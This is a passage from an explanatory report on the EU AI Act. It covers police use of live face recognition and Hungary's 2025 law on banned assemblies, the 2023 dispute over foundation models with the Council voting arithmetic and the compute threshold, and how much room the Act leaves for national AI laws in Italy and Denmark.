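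Lawyers disagree about whether Article 4(2) TEU, which leaves national security to the member states, required such a wide exclusion. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exclusion conflicts with Court of Justice rulings from 2020 and 2022. In those cases, which concerned the retention of telephone and internet data, governments argued that national security measures fell outside EU law. Vogiatzoglou reads the rulings to mean that private companies remain subject to EU law when they do national security work, and that states must justify any exception. A jurist from Parliament's conservative group said that the exclusion violated fundamental rights and every constitution.

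The argument is stronger for contractors than for the intelligence services. The 2020 ruling on French and Belgian law also accepted that measures a state carries out directly, without placing duties on telecoms companies, could fall under national law alone. For contractors, Article 2(3) probably excludes more than the treaty required. That does not make it unlawful, because Parliament and the Council may choose to leave an activity out of a law. But if the treaty did not require their exclusion, an ordinary amendment of the Act could bring contractors back in. Contractors still have to comply with national constitutions and any data protection rules that cover their work.

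### A festival in two countries

Suppose police want live face recognition at the gates of a three-day music festival, which counts as a public place even though visitors need tickets. One country has passed an enabling law that covers every purpose and offence the Act permits, while its neighbour has passed no such law.

In the country with the law, police still cannot scan the crowd for pickpockets or for people who caused trouble last year, because neither is a permitted purpose. They can look for a man wanted for rape if they have evidence that he will attend. They complete the rights assessment, register the system and ask a judge to approve a search for this one man, at the gates, for three days. The cameras still have to scan every visitor to find him, which was the main reason people wanted a complete ban. When the software reports a match, an officer checks it. If a child goes missing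 on the second evening, police can search for the child at once and ask the judge within 24 hours.

In the neighbouring country, police may not use live identification for either search, however urgent the child's case. If national law lets them film the gates, they can compare the suspect's photograph with the recording after the festival, by which time the suspect has probably left.

In either country, the Act would not apply to an intelligence service that used the same cameras exclusively for national security. Preventing a terrorist attack is both a permitted police purpose and a typical task of an intelligence service. So whether the Act protects visitors may depend on which agency is looking for the attacker and how it describes the operation.

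### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

On 18 March 2025, about six weeks after the ban on live identification began to apply, Hungary's parliament changed three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. *Legal analysis*, by the digital rights network EDRi, explains the changes. One banned assemblies that "depict or promote" homosexuality, including Budapest Pride, under a rule in the child protection law. Another made attending them an infraction, or minor offence, punishable by a fine. The amendments also let police use face recognition for every infraction, even jaywalking. Until then, police could use it only for infractions that carried a jail sentence.

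The technical procedure matters to the legal question. A state forensic institute keeps templates made from photographs in identity cards, passports and driving licences. In its standard procedure, two experts must independently agree on a match. For infractions, police can instead send a still image directly to the system. It returns codes for the five closest matches, and the police choose among them.

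If police used this procedure to identify marchers live, no exception would apply. Attending a banned march is not among the 16 offences. Organising one is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to one year in prison, but it is not on the list either. The Hungarian law could not serve as an enabling law under Article 5(5) because it has none of the required safeguards. A Hungarian government would therefore have to argue that the identification was not live, or that the Act's ban does not cover infractions.

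A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that legality would depend on whether police used the software in real time or afterwards. EDRi cites the Commission's guidelines, under which a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place. An officer who sends a picture from the march and fines someone still there would break the ban, while one who goes through the footage a week later probably would not. EDRi argues that the Hungarian law itself violates the Act because it permits live use. This is harder to establish, since Article 5 bans the use of a system and EDRi was still asking the police how theirs worked.

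EDRi has a better case on infractions. The Act defines law enforcement by reference to criminal offences, but when EU judges decide whether an offence is criminal, they consider its nature and penalty as well as its label in national law. Hungarian law itself treats data about infractions as police data. If the ban did not cover infractions, people would have less protection from live surveillance when police investigate an offence punishable by a fine than when they investigate a murder.

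If police searched only recordings, the Act would offer little help until December 2027, and the case would depend on data protection law. Brando Benifei, who helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Euronews that using the technology at the march would clearly breach the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. EDRi relies instead on the separate directive on police data. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that Hungary had not invoked national security but could easily do so. That argument would have been unconvincing, because the government presented the law as child protection and applied it to every minor infraction.

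In heise online's *Pride parades*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reports that in October 2025 rights groups were still urging the Commission to open infringement proceedings. The first legal defeat came on other grounds in April 2026, when the Court of Justice ruled against the part of the child protection law on which the assembly ban depended. The Commission had started that case before the AI Act existed.

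Viktor Orbán's party also lost power that spring. The police accepted the next Budapest Pride, planned for 27 June 2026, but the rules on assemblies and face recognition remained in force. HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől* (2026) reports that six organisations asked the new government to repeal the assembly ban and restore the earlier limits on face recognition. Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026) reports that parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October to reform the child protection law. Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) mentions no change to the face recognition rules, and human rights advocates were still calling for a review of other discriminatory laws.

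### Whether protection should depend on the country

Rights groups object that a person's protection from live surveillance now varies by member state. AlgorithmWatch's *Pride With Pride! Stop Mass Surveillance at Pride, Stop Face Recognition Now* argues from Hungary's example that every member state should completely ban face recognition in public places. In a statement published before the final deal, ENAR feared that partial bans would "legitimise rather than limit" surveillance. A government that had never considered live identification now has a list of approved purposes it can copy into national law.

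The governments reply that policing is a national responsibility. The treaties leave public order, internal security and national security to the member states, and countries differ in the threats they face and in how much people trust the police. Under the Act, each national parliament has to vote for live identification before police may use it, so the decision belongs to politicians whom the country's voters can remove.

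This reply justifies some variation, but not complete freedom. The EU has had common rules on police data since 2016, so EU law already covered some police work before the Act. A parliamentary vote was a weak safeguard in Hungary, where the majority needed only a day to pass the law. The Act's common limits help in that situation because no national majority bound by them can lawfully authorise live identification of peaceful marchers.

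Someone still has to enforce those limits. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would matter little in practice, because national constitutions also protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was less confident, saying that oversight usually begins only after a violation and that the people most affected often cannot complain or do not expect anyone to take a complaint seriously.

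## The dispute over foundation models and the final votes

The Act came closest to failing in November 2023, over foundation models, a month before the police clauses held up the final trilogue. A developer trains these models on a large and varied body of data, and other companies adapt them to many tasks. The Commission had proposed no rules for foundation models.

Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, attribute the April 2021 proposal's gap on foundation models partly to timing. Few people outside the field knew of these models then, and the first calls to regulate them came that August. The proposal's focus on intended purpose was also an obstacle. In December 2022, the Council's general approach left the developers' duties to a later implementing act.

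Parliament wanted the duties in the law itself. Article 28b of its June 2023 position applied to every developer of a foundation model, regardless of how customers used it. One argument for this was that some harm happens before anyone builds an application. TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members* cites an example from a report signed by more than 50 experts and institutions, in which a developer violates people's privacy to collect training data. Also in June 2023, more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that Parliament's rules would make Europe fall behind the United States.

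After the trilogue of 24 October, the two sides seemed close to a compromise with two tiers of duties. Spain, which held the Council Presidency, put it into a draft on 5 November. All developers would have to document what their models can and cannot do and show that they respected copyright. Developers of the most powerful models, most of them outside Europe, would also have to register them in an EU database, assess systemic risks and undergo audits. TIME attributes the tiers to the Commission, while *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Bareis, 2023) attributes them to Parliament and the Spanish presidency.

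The negotiators still disagreed about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, and Parliament wanted them written into the Act.

### The breakdown in November

On 9 November, at a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. Parliament's team met the Spanish presidency the next day and left early. Table.Media's *AI Act: negotiations in technical trilogue canceled* (2023) reports that the team left because Spain no longer had a clear mandate from the governments it represented.

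Kai Zenner, an adviser to Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room, he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he put them at 50%. Time was short because Parliament faced elections in June 2024. Without a deal by about February, the Act would probably have had to wait for the new members. The dispute also endangered the rest of the law. Dragoş Tudorache, who led the negotiations for Parliament alongside Brando Benifei, said that foundation models, police use and the division of enforcement powers were linked and had to be solved at the same time.

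On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They welcomed the Act as a whole and accepted rules for general-purpose systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. But they rejected the two tiers and "un-tested norms" for the underlying models, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

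The mandatory part was a model card, a document that describes a model's capabilities and limits. The non-paper suggested that the card might give the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, companies could report breaches to it, and it should publish suspected violations. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches during an observation period, the EU could create sanctions after a further impact assessment.

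Bareis objects that a rule without enforcement is hardly mandatory, and that the plan would move costs from the largest AI companies to the thousands of firms and public bodies that use their models. The Estonian company with the hiring program, for example, would have had to prove that its product met the high-risk requirements using whatever the developer chose to put on a model card. If the card was wrong, the developer would initially have faced bad publicity but no fine.

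The Commission proposed a compromise on 19 November. Its text replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", the term now in the Act. It required model cards from every provider and kept a second tier for models with systemic risk, which it proposed to identify initially by the computing power used in training. The second tier's duties were weak. Kohn and van Neerven mention extra monitoring obligations but no sanctions, and TIME describes only a non-binding code of conduct.

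Parliament's negotiators accepted this text as a basis for talks on 21 November, but not as the final outcome. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes another meeting on 27 November that made no progress. Parliament would accept a code of conduct if the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact for those with systemic risk. It also suggested criteria that officials could update as the technology changed. The presidency replied that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. Two days later the ambassadors in Coreper began to prepare a revised mandate and were due to discuss it again on 1 December, five days before the trilogue.

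### Three large countries and a missing fourth

Under the Council's voting rules, the three governments could stop the law only if another government joined them, but news reports at the time generally assumed that they could do it alone. After the non-paper appeared, Table.Media expected that statutory rules on foundation models would not get a qualified majority in the Council.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives the population figures for votes in 2023. Germany had 18.59% of the EU's population, France 15.16% and Italy 13.32%, a combined 47.07%. The other 24 countries had about 236.9 million people, some 54 million fewer than the 290.9 million needed for 65%. But a blocking minority needs at least four countries, so the law would still have passed with the votes of the other 24.

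Any fourth country would have given the group a veto, even Malta, whose 0.12% of the population would have raised the group's share to 47.19%. An abstention also counts towards the minority, so a small country with doubts about the Act could have stopped it without voting no, while saying that it had taken no side.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023) lists the new figures that applied when the ambassadors voted on the final text in February 2024. By then Austria and Slovakia also had reservations, which made them potential fourth and fifth objectors.

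| Governments voting against or abstaining | Share of EU population | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy (2023) | 47.07% | Law passes: only three members |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta (2023) | 47.19% | Law blocked |
| Germany, France, Italy, Austria (2024) | 49.10% | Law blocked |
| France, Italy, Austria, Slovakia (2024) | 31.59% | Law passes: not above 35% |

In November the three had no veto of their own, but Spain could hardly rely on that. It would have had to be certain that none of the other 24 governments would abstain, and willing to outvote the EU's three largest countries on a law that their own authorities would have to enforce. In February the outcome depended on Germany. Without Germany, the four remaining doubters would have needed another country at least as large as the Netherlands to block the law.

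### Why the three governments objected

Critics mostly blamed lobbying by two foundation model developers, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. TIME's reporting gives them good grounds. Cédric O, President Macron's former digital minister, part-owned and advised Mistral. He helped organise the executives' letter and said in October that the Act could "kill" the company. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on a committee that advised the French government on generative AI. On a panel with Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, the head of Aleph Alpha argued against any regulation of the underlying technology. Habeck named Aleph Alpha as a company that might struggle with rules that very large firms could manage.

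This shows that both companies had access to ministers and that ministers repeated their arguments. It is harder to show that the companies changed anyone's mind. Italy signed the non-paper even though it had no developer of similar prominence. The tiers would have put the heavier duties mainly on American rivals. Mistral and Aleph Alpha presumably opposed the tiers anyway because they hoped to reach the upper one themselves. Aleph Alpha had just announced $500 million in funding.

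Bareis also points to the large American companies, citing an estimate that technology firms spend more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU institutions. The American companies would have gained from the non-paper, but the evidence on the November reversal concerns the European companies.

Industrial policy explains more, since it covers all three countries. In June, Macron had promised €500 million for AI "champions", and in August Germany announced it would nearly double its public funding for AI research, to almost €1 billion. After a joint cabinet meeting in October, Chancellor Olaf Scholz said that France and Germany did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. Later that month, the economy ministers of all three countries met in Rome and promised to cut administrative burdens on companies. Negotiators called the reversal of 9 November unexpected, although ministers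 had already announced much of it.

The three governments argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lie in the application. This fits the product-safety scheme on which the Act rests, and Mensch told TIME that only rules on applications could be enforced. The usual reply is that a security gap or a bias in a model spreads to every product built on it, and that the thousands of small companies making those products are badly placed to find it. The principle only partly explains the governments' position, because they accepted some regulation of the technology as long as it was light and carried no fines at the start. Their non-paper proposed an obligatory document for every model, with possible penalties later, and France had drafted duties for general-purpose systems when it held the Presidency in 2022.

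### The December deal

The trilogue began on 6 December. IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* reports that the negotiators had agreed provisional terms on general-purpose AI by early Thursday, 7 December. Talks then stalled over the police clauses until late on 8 December, which is why some chronologies date the agreement to the 9th.

No public source shows exactly how the presidency moved from codes of conduct on 27 November to binding duties ten days later. It probably helped that the governments wanted police exceptions, which Parliament could grant in the same deal, and that the duties Parliament obtained were lighter than those in the Spanish draft.

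| | Spanish draft, 5 November | Non-paper, 18 November | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Technical documentation; proof of compliance with copyright law | Model card under a code of conduct | Technical documentation; information for companies that build on the model; copyright policy; summary of training material |
| Most capable models | Registration, risk assessment and audits | No second tier | Testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
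| Who defines the second tier | The Commission, within 18 months | No one | The Act, by a threshold that the Commission can change |

Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model belongs in the upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb puts the total at about six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the training text would bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

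Mistral's first model, released in September 2023, had about 7 billion parameters. It would have had to be trained on about 240 trillion tokens to cross the threshold, far more text than any developer used. The threshold therefore did not affect Mistral at first, but it would affect the larger models the company hoped to build.

Computing power is a rough measure of risk. Developers can estimate it before training begins and authorities can check it fairly easily, but a better training method can produce the same abilities with less computing power. To account for this, the Act lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, and it lets the Commission place a model that falls below the threshold in the upper tier or change the threshold by delegated act.

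Developers of open models have lighter duties. A developer that publishes a model's parameters under a free and open-source licence does not have to write the technical documentation or inform the companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training material, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The exemption suited Mistral, which had released its first models openly.

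The Act kept the code as a code of practice, which providers help to write and may sign. Providers can show compliance with the Act by following the code, and those that refuse must show it in some other way. The three governments had wanted the code to replace legal duties, but it became a way of meeting them.

Supervision went to the European Commission alone. Its slides list the AI Office's powers as evaluating models, requesting measures and issuing fines.

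### The last objections

In January 2024 it was unclear whether the agreement had a majority in the Council. Belgium had taken over the Presidency and sent the final text to the governments. Mangin reports in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting* that France and Germany wanted to reopen the rules on general-purpose AI and that some governments wanted a smaller role for the new AI Office.

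Germany's coalition was divided. The liberal FDP, the party of digital minister Volker Wissing, wanted looser rules. A German government that cannot agree on a position customarily abstains in the Council, so the division could have counted as a vote against the Act. On 30 January Wissing announced that Germany would support it.

According to IAPP's *EU countries vote unanimously to approve AI Act*, a spokesman for Wissing said that Germany had asked the European Commission to clarify that the Act did not apply to AI in medical devices. In its *Statement of the Commission on the AI Act implementation work* (2024), the Commission instead promised an expert group of national authorities to advise on applying the Act alongside the laws on medical devices and machinery, and on avoiding duplicate procedures. That presupposes that the Act does apply to such devices.

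France followed Germany in supporting the agreement. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France obtained regular updates of the systemic-risk threshold and protection for trade secrets in the training summaries. "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard", the economy ministry explained. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) describes the outcome as a retreat, in which France gave up its objections to a summary it thought too broad and a threshold it thought too low. The Commission's statement supports Open Future's reading. In it, the Commission says it will bear in mind how fast models are improving when it updates the criteria, but gives neither a date nor a number. France also had much less bargaining power with Germany in favour.

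The ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Austria, Slovakia and the Commission had statements added to the record. CCIA Europe (2024), a lobby group for technology companies, said the same day that many of the new rules remained unclear.

Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed on 21 May, also unanimously according to Open Future's *Council approves the AI Act*. Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains statements that two governments attached. France listed the promises the Commission had made in February, evidently to hold the Commission to them. Austria, by contrast, wanted stricter rules. Besides its concerns about police use, it complained that companies in regulatory sandboxes would have too much freedom to reuse personal data. It also thought the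 Commission's power to extend the high-risk list was too narrow, because products such as virtual assistants fall outside the fields already on the list.

### Who gained, and what the objectors did next

Parliament gained the most on questions of principle. The law contains binding duties for models and fines for breaking them, and it sets the threshold in its own text, as Parliament had demanded in the autumn. But Parliament gave up a lot in return, since the upper tier covers few models and developers do not have to submit to the audits proposed in the Spanish draft.

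The three governments lost on binding duties but kept more of their non-paper than is obvious from the final text. The technical documentation resembles their model card, and industry helps work out the details through the code of practice. The duties applied from August 2025 but the fines only from August 2026, so providers had a year without penalties. Small companies that build on other firms' models gained a legal right to information that the non-paper would have left to a code. The Commission became the only supervisor of these models, a power that no government had proposed to give it in 2021.

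France had once wanted a code instead of a law, but in January 2025 it urged the Commission to finish the code that the law required. *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025) reports that the French document also called for a new threshold by 2 August and a pause in new legislation. At the same time, it proposed extending the EU's rules on dominant digital platforms to AI, which would mostly affect American companies. Its wording on copyright was cautious because the culture ministry sided with authors and artists while the economy ministry was promoting companies such as Mistral.

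Mistral and Aleph Alpha also came round and signed the finished code in the summer of 2025, but Meta refused. The threshold remained in dispute. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to relieve their own firms. Experts outside industry, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision. The decision belongs to the Commission. France and Germany could block its choice in the Council of the EU only if at least 18 other governments also objected, because the Council requires 20 votes, rather than the usual 15, when it is not voting on a Commission proposal.

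## What national parliaments may still legislate on AI

In the summer of 2025, Italy's parliament was finishing its own AI law. The government had drafted it before the Council's final vote on the AI Act, and the Commission had already objected to parts of it. The law covers children, doctors, lawyers, judges, employers and deepfakes, so it is a good test of how much the Act leaves to national parliaments.

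### How far the Act displaces national law

The EU and its members share the power to legislate for the internal market, but under Article 2(2) TFEU a member state may use that power only as far as the EU has not. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) explains that EU law then "occupies the field", as lawyers usually put it, and national parliaments may act there only if that law lets them. Recital 1 of the Act applies the same rule to the development, sale and use of AI systems.

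The rule also limits national law on AI systems that the Act barely regulates. Suppose Portugal's parliament wanted to require a yearly audit of software that recommends music. The Act imposes almost no duties on such software, but Portugal probably still could not require the audit, because the Act covers AI systems in general and EU lawmakers chose to leave the low-risk ones alone. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, an article in *Common Market Law Review*, calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" that displaces national law on nearly all AI systems while placing obligations on only a fraction of them. On this view, the Act removes more regulation than it adds. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) had warned a few months after the Commission's proposal that full harmonisation could displace legitimate national rules.

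Some lawyers read the Act less strictly. Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul “ddl intelligenza artificiale”*, cites a colleague's view that the Act leaves states too much room to count as full harmonisation in the strict sense, though it is not minimum harmonisation either. A defender of the Portuguese audit could quote Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who wrote in a case about Airbnb that an EU regulation does not prevent national rules on matters outside its scope. Burelli answers that hardly any use of AI falls outside the Act's scope, since it applies in every sector it does not expressly exclude. Burelli's reading fits the text better, but recitals are not binding by themselves, and only the Court can settle how far the Act displaces national law.

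A parliament may not copy the Act into national law either. The Court held in 1973 that states must not reissue a regulation's provisions as their own, because people would no longer recognise them as EU law, on which the Court has the last word. Agrati (2025) writes in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* that national measures may still put a regulation into practice if they do not obstruct its direct effect, do not hide its EU origin and stay within the discretion it gives.

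### The openings the Act leaves

The Act expressly lets national parliaments adopt rules more favourable to workers, decide whether police may use live face recognition, and set penalties within the Act's ceilings. They may also regulate what the Act excludes, such as military systems and purely private use, subject to other EU law.

General laws on fraud, contracts, copyright and duty of care also apply unchanged when AI is involved. The difficulty begins when a parliament writes an AI-specific rule in one of these fields.

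The clause on workers is the widest of the clauses that expressly let national parliaments legislate. Comparitech's *AI legislation* mentions a 2022 Greek law on transparency and fairness in employers' use of AI for personnel decisions. Greece can keep this law without asking the Commission, to the extent that it favours employees.

Gill-Pedro argues that Article 27 also leaves room for national law. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess credit or price life and health insurance to examine the effects on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. The European Parliament had wanted this duty to apply to all deployers of high-risk AI, but negotiators narrowed it in the trilogues. Gill-Pedro argues that the Act fully harmonises providers' duties, since different national standards would keep products out of some markets,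 but that Article 27 sets only a minimum for deployers. If a town council investigates a system more thoroughly than the Act requires and then decides not to use it, the provider still has access to the market. Gill-Pedro compares this to national rules on how shops sell goods, which the Court has since 1993 generally not treated as obstacles to trade if they affect domestic and foreign goods equally.

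The comparison works well for one council or one hospital, but it is less convincing for a statute that bans every public body from using a certain kind of system. In policing or social benefits, the state may be the only customer, so such a statute would keep the product off the market as completely as a technical requirement would.

### The derogations in Article 114

A state that wants to depart from a harmonised rule can also ask the Commission for permission under Article 114 TFEU, but the conditions are narrow. Paragraph 4 lets it keep an existing national rule for reasons such as public security, public health, the environment or the working environment. However, few member states had AI rules to keep when the Act was adopted.

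Under paragraph 5, a state that wants to introduce new rules must have new scientific evidence relating to the environment or the working environment, and the problem must be specific to that state and have arisen after the EU law's adoption. Discrimination by lending software does not qualify, however good the evidence, because it concerns neither subject. Software that sets an exhausting pace in warehouses might fall under the working environment, but a parliament can regulate it without permission under the Act's clause on workers.

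The Commission has six months to decide, and if it does not, the national rule counts as approved. It can take up to six months more if the matter is complex and human health is not in danger. It checks whether the rule discriminates, disguises a restriction on trade or obstructs the internal market. If it approves the rule, it must immediately consider whether to propose a change to the EU law (paragraph 7). Under paragraph 8, a state can also raise a specific public health problem with the Commission. Paragraph 9 lets the Commission or another member state take a country that misuses these powers straight to the Court. Paragraph 10 provides for safeguard clauses in EU laws, which let national authorities take temporary measures against a danger, subject to EU control. None of these paragraphs gives a state a general right to protect fundamental rights more strongly than the common law does.

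### How the Commission sees a national draft

The Commission often learns of a planned national rule through Directive 2015/1535, which is much older in substance than the AI Act. It applies to technical rules, which include product specifications and rules aimed at online services. The procedure has five steps:

1. The government sends the Commission the draft and its reasons. The Commission passes the draft to the other member states.
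2. The country must wait three months from the day the Commission receives the draft before adopting it.
3. During that time the Commission and other governments may send comments, which the country must take into account as far as possible. If they think the draft would obstruct free movement, they may send a detailed opinion. This extends the wait to four months in total for rules on online services and to six for most rules on products.
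4. The government reports to the Commission on what it will do about a detailed opinion.
5. After adoption it sends the Commission the final text.

If the EU is already working on a law on the same subject, the Commission can make the country wait a year or longer.

Parliament may still pass the draft unchanged after a detailed opinion, once the waiting period is over. The Commission then has to decide whether to bring infringement proceedings under Article 258 TFEU, which can take years. In the meantime, a company can ask a national court to set the rule aside because it conflicts with the Act. A government that never notifies its draft is in a weaker position, because a 1996 ruling requires national courts to refuse to apply a technical rule against private parties if the state failed to notify it, even if the rule's content is lawful.

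### What Italy's law contains

Italy adopted Law 132/2025 on 23 September 2025, and it entered into force on 10 October. Part of it applies the Act by naming the Italian authorities and instructing the government to give them powers and to set penalties by decree. The law firm DLA Piper says the legislature meant the law to create no obligations beyond those in EU law, but the law's contents make that hard to accept.

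Italy's AI law requires a parent's consent before a child under 14 may have access to AI technologies, and before anyone processes the child's data in that connection (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2025). From 14, children can consent to the data processing themselves. The data rule has a basis in the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets states set the age for consent to online services between 13 and 16, but the access rule does not. Recital 9 of the AI Act protects national laws on minors only if they are not specific to AI, so it does not protect the access rule. A company that offers a chatbot in all 27 countries may need a separate age check for Italy.

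In Italy, professionals such as lawyers and accountants may use AI only to support their own work and must tell clients about it. Employers must inform staff when they use AI, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Italy enacts Law No. 132/2025 on artificial intelligence* (2025). The AI Act's clause on workers covers the employers' duty, but nothing in the Act expressly permits the rule on professionals. Italy can argue that it is regulating professional conduct, not software. The counterargument is that Recital 1 also refers to the use of AI, and that the Italian rule applies to programs the Act considers harmless.

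Other parts of the law are less related to the Act. They confirm copyright in works made with AI if the works result from a human author's intellectual contribution, set aside roughly €1 billion for investment in AI, telecoms and cybersecurity, and make some existing crimes more serious if the offender uses AI.

The Italian government has since added decrees. NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) describes Legislative Decree 160/2026, which changes criminal law and civil liability and allows live biometric identification with a court's authorisation. Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* (2026) covers another decree, in force since 23 October 2026, which adapts Italian law to the Act. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Legislative decrees*, a draft from June would void dismissals and other employment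 decisions based solely on automated processing by AI. This rule would go beyond the Act, but it would be lawful because it favours workers.

### What the Commission objected to

Italy notified its draft on 2 August 2024, the day after the Act entered into force, and the Commission sent a detailed opinion on 4 November. Agrati and Burelli, citing an Italian parliamentary record, describe objections to two articles that contained technical rules. One covered labels on AI-generated broadcasts and videos, and the other directed public authorities to favour suppliers that kept critical data in Italy.

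Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation* gives a much longer list. It includes the draft's definition of AI models, its limits on AI in the professions and the courts, the information owed to patients, the independence of the supervisory authorities, and penalties. Both accounts may be right, since the Commission can object formally to technical rules and comment on the rest in the same letter. The changes Parliament made support the longer list, because they go well beyond the two articles. Agrati compares the wording before and after:

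| Subject | Government's draft | After Parliament's changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Own definition, wider than the Act's | Reference to the Act's definition |
| Broadcasts and videos | Visible "IA" mark at the start and end; a way for uploaders to declare AI content | Deleted |
| Public purchasing | Authorities favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Authorities may favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy |
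| Health care | Patients learn of the use of AI, its benefits and its decision logic | Patients learn of the use of AI |
| Professions | AI permitted only for support tasks | Use of AI "aimed at" support tasks only |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and for legal research | Judges keep every decision on law, facts and evidence |

The deleted article shows that a national rule can conflict with the Act by adding very little. Italy wanted the same result as the labelling duties in Article 50 but prescribed the label's letters and where they had to appear, so a broadcaster would have needed an Italian version of each programme. Burelli considers the clause on video platforms unlawful even if it added no duty, because it repeated what the Act already requires.

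Lawyers disagree about how far Italy met the Commission's objections. The law firm ADVANT Nctm wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025), after the Senate's first vote, that only the problem of definitions had been solved. Agrati finds that Parliament accepted most of the Commission's remarks, and this account is more persuasive because it quotes the changes. Some of them were small, however. Replacing "permitted for" with "aimed at" may not have given much more freedom, since the word "only" remained. On public purchasing, members had proposed extending the preference for data centres in Italy to those elsewhere in the EU, which would have met the objection. Parliament instead softened the verb and kept the preference for Italy. It also kept the supervisory authorities whose independence the Commission had questioned.

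Agrati doubts that Italy needed its AI law. One article refers readers to the EU Act for anything the Italian law does not expressly provide, which reverses the order of precedence. Officials who have to apply both will probably start with the Italian text, even where the Act should prevail, and a citizen would have to go to court to correct them. Burelli thinks the reasons for the law were mostly political. DLA Piper, however, reports that many in the Italian technology sector see the law as a benchmark, and that companies in Italy have clearer rules than those in countries still drafting theirs.

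### Deepfakes in Italy and Denmark

Italy's deepfake crime caused much less trouble than the deleted labels. Anyone who harms a person by spreading AI-falsified images, video or voices of them without their consent can receive up to five years in prison if the material is likely to deceive. Hogan Lovells does not list the crime among the objections, probably because it punishes what a person does with an AI system's output and sets no requirement for the system itself.

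Denmark adopted its law to apply the Act in May 2025, earlier than Italy. The law deals mainly with supervision and enforcement. To address deepfakes, the Danish government proposed a change to copyright law in 2025 that would give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their appearance and voice. A person could demand the removal of an imitation published without consent and claim compensation under the ordinary rules. The protection would last for 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Comparitech lists the change as under way.

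In Italy a deepfake victim can leave the investigation to the police, but prosecutors have to prove a crime. In Denmark the victim could act without proving any intent to deceive, but would have to find the person responsible or turn to the platform. The duty to label deepfakes under Article 50 of the Act still applies in both countries. A clearly labelled video of a neighbour could meet that duty and still infringe the Danish right, while the Italian offence would probably not apply if the label kept people from believing the video.

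The better reading of the Act is that parliaments may decide which harms are unlawful, as long as they do not prescribe how providers build, test or label AI systems. A strict reading of Recital 1 might rule out both countries' measures because they restrict a use of AI, but it would also displace much of the law on defamation and fraud whenever the offender used an AI system. A rule that covers any convincing forgery is easier to defend as a rule about harm than one written for AI alone. The Danish proposal is closer to the first kind because it protects against digital imitations regardless of which program made them.

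### Counting national AI laws

In September 2025, Italy and Denmark were the only surveyed countries with a national AI law, according to *EU AI Act implementation* (2025) by Cullen International, a firm that tracks regulation. By April 2026 Finland had joined them, and Cullen International (2026) counted three such laws in 19 countries. In June, Cullen International (2026) covered 21 member states and counted four laws, including one in Slovenia. Ten more countries had proposals: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Spain and Sweden. The other seven had neither.

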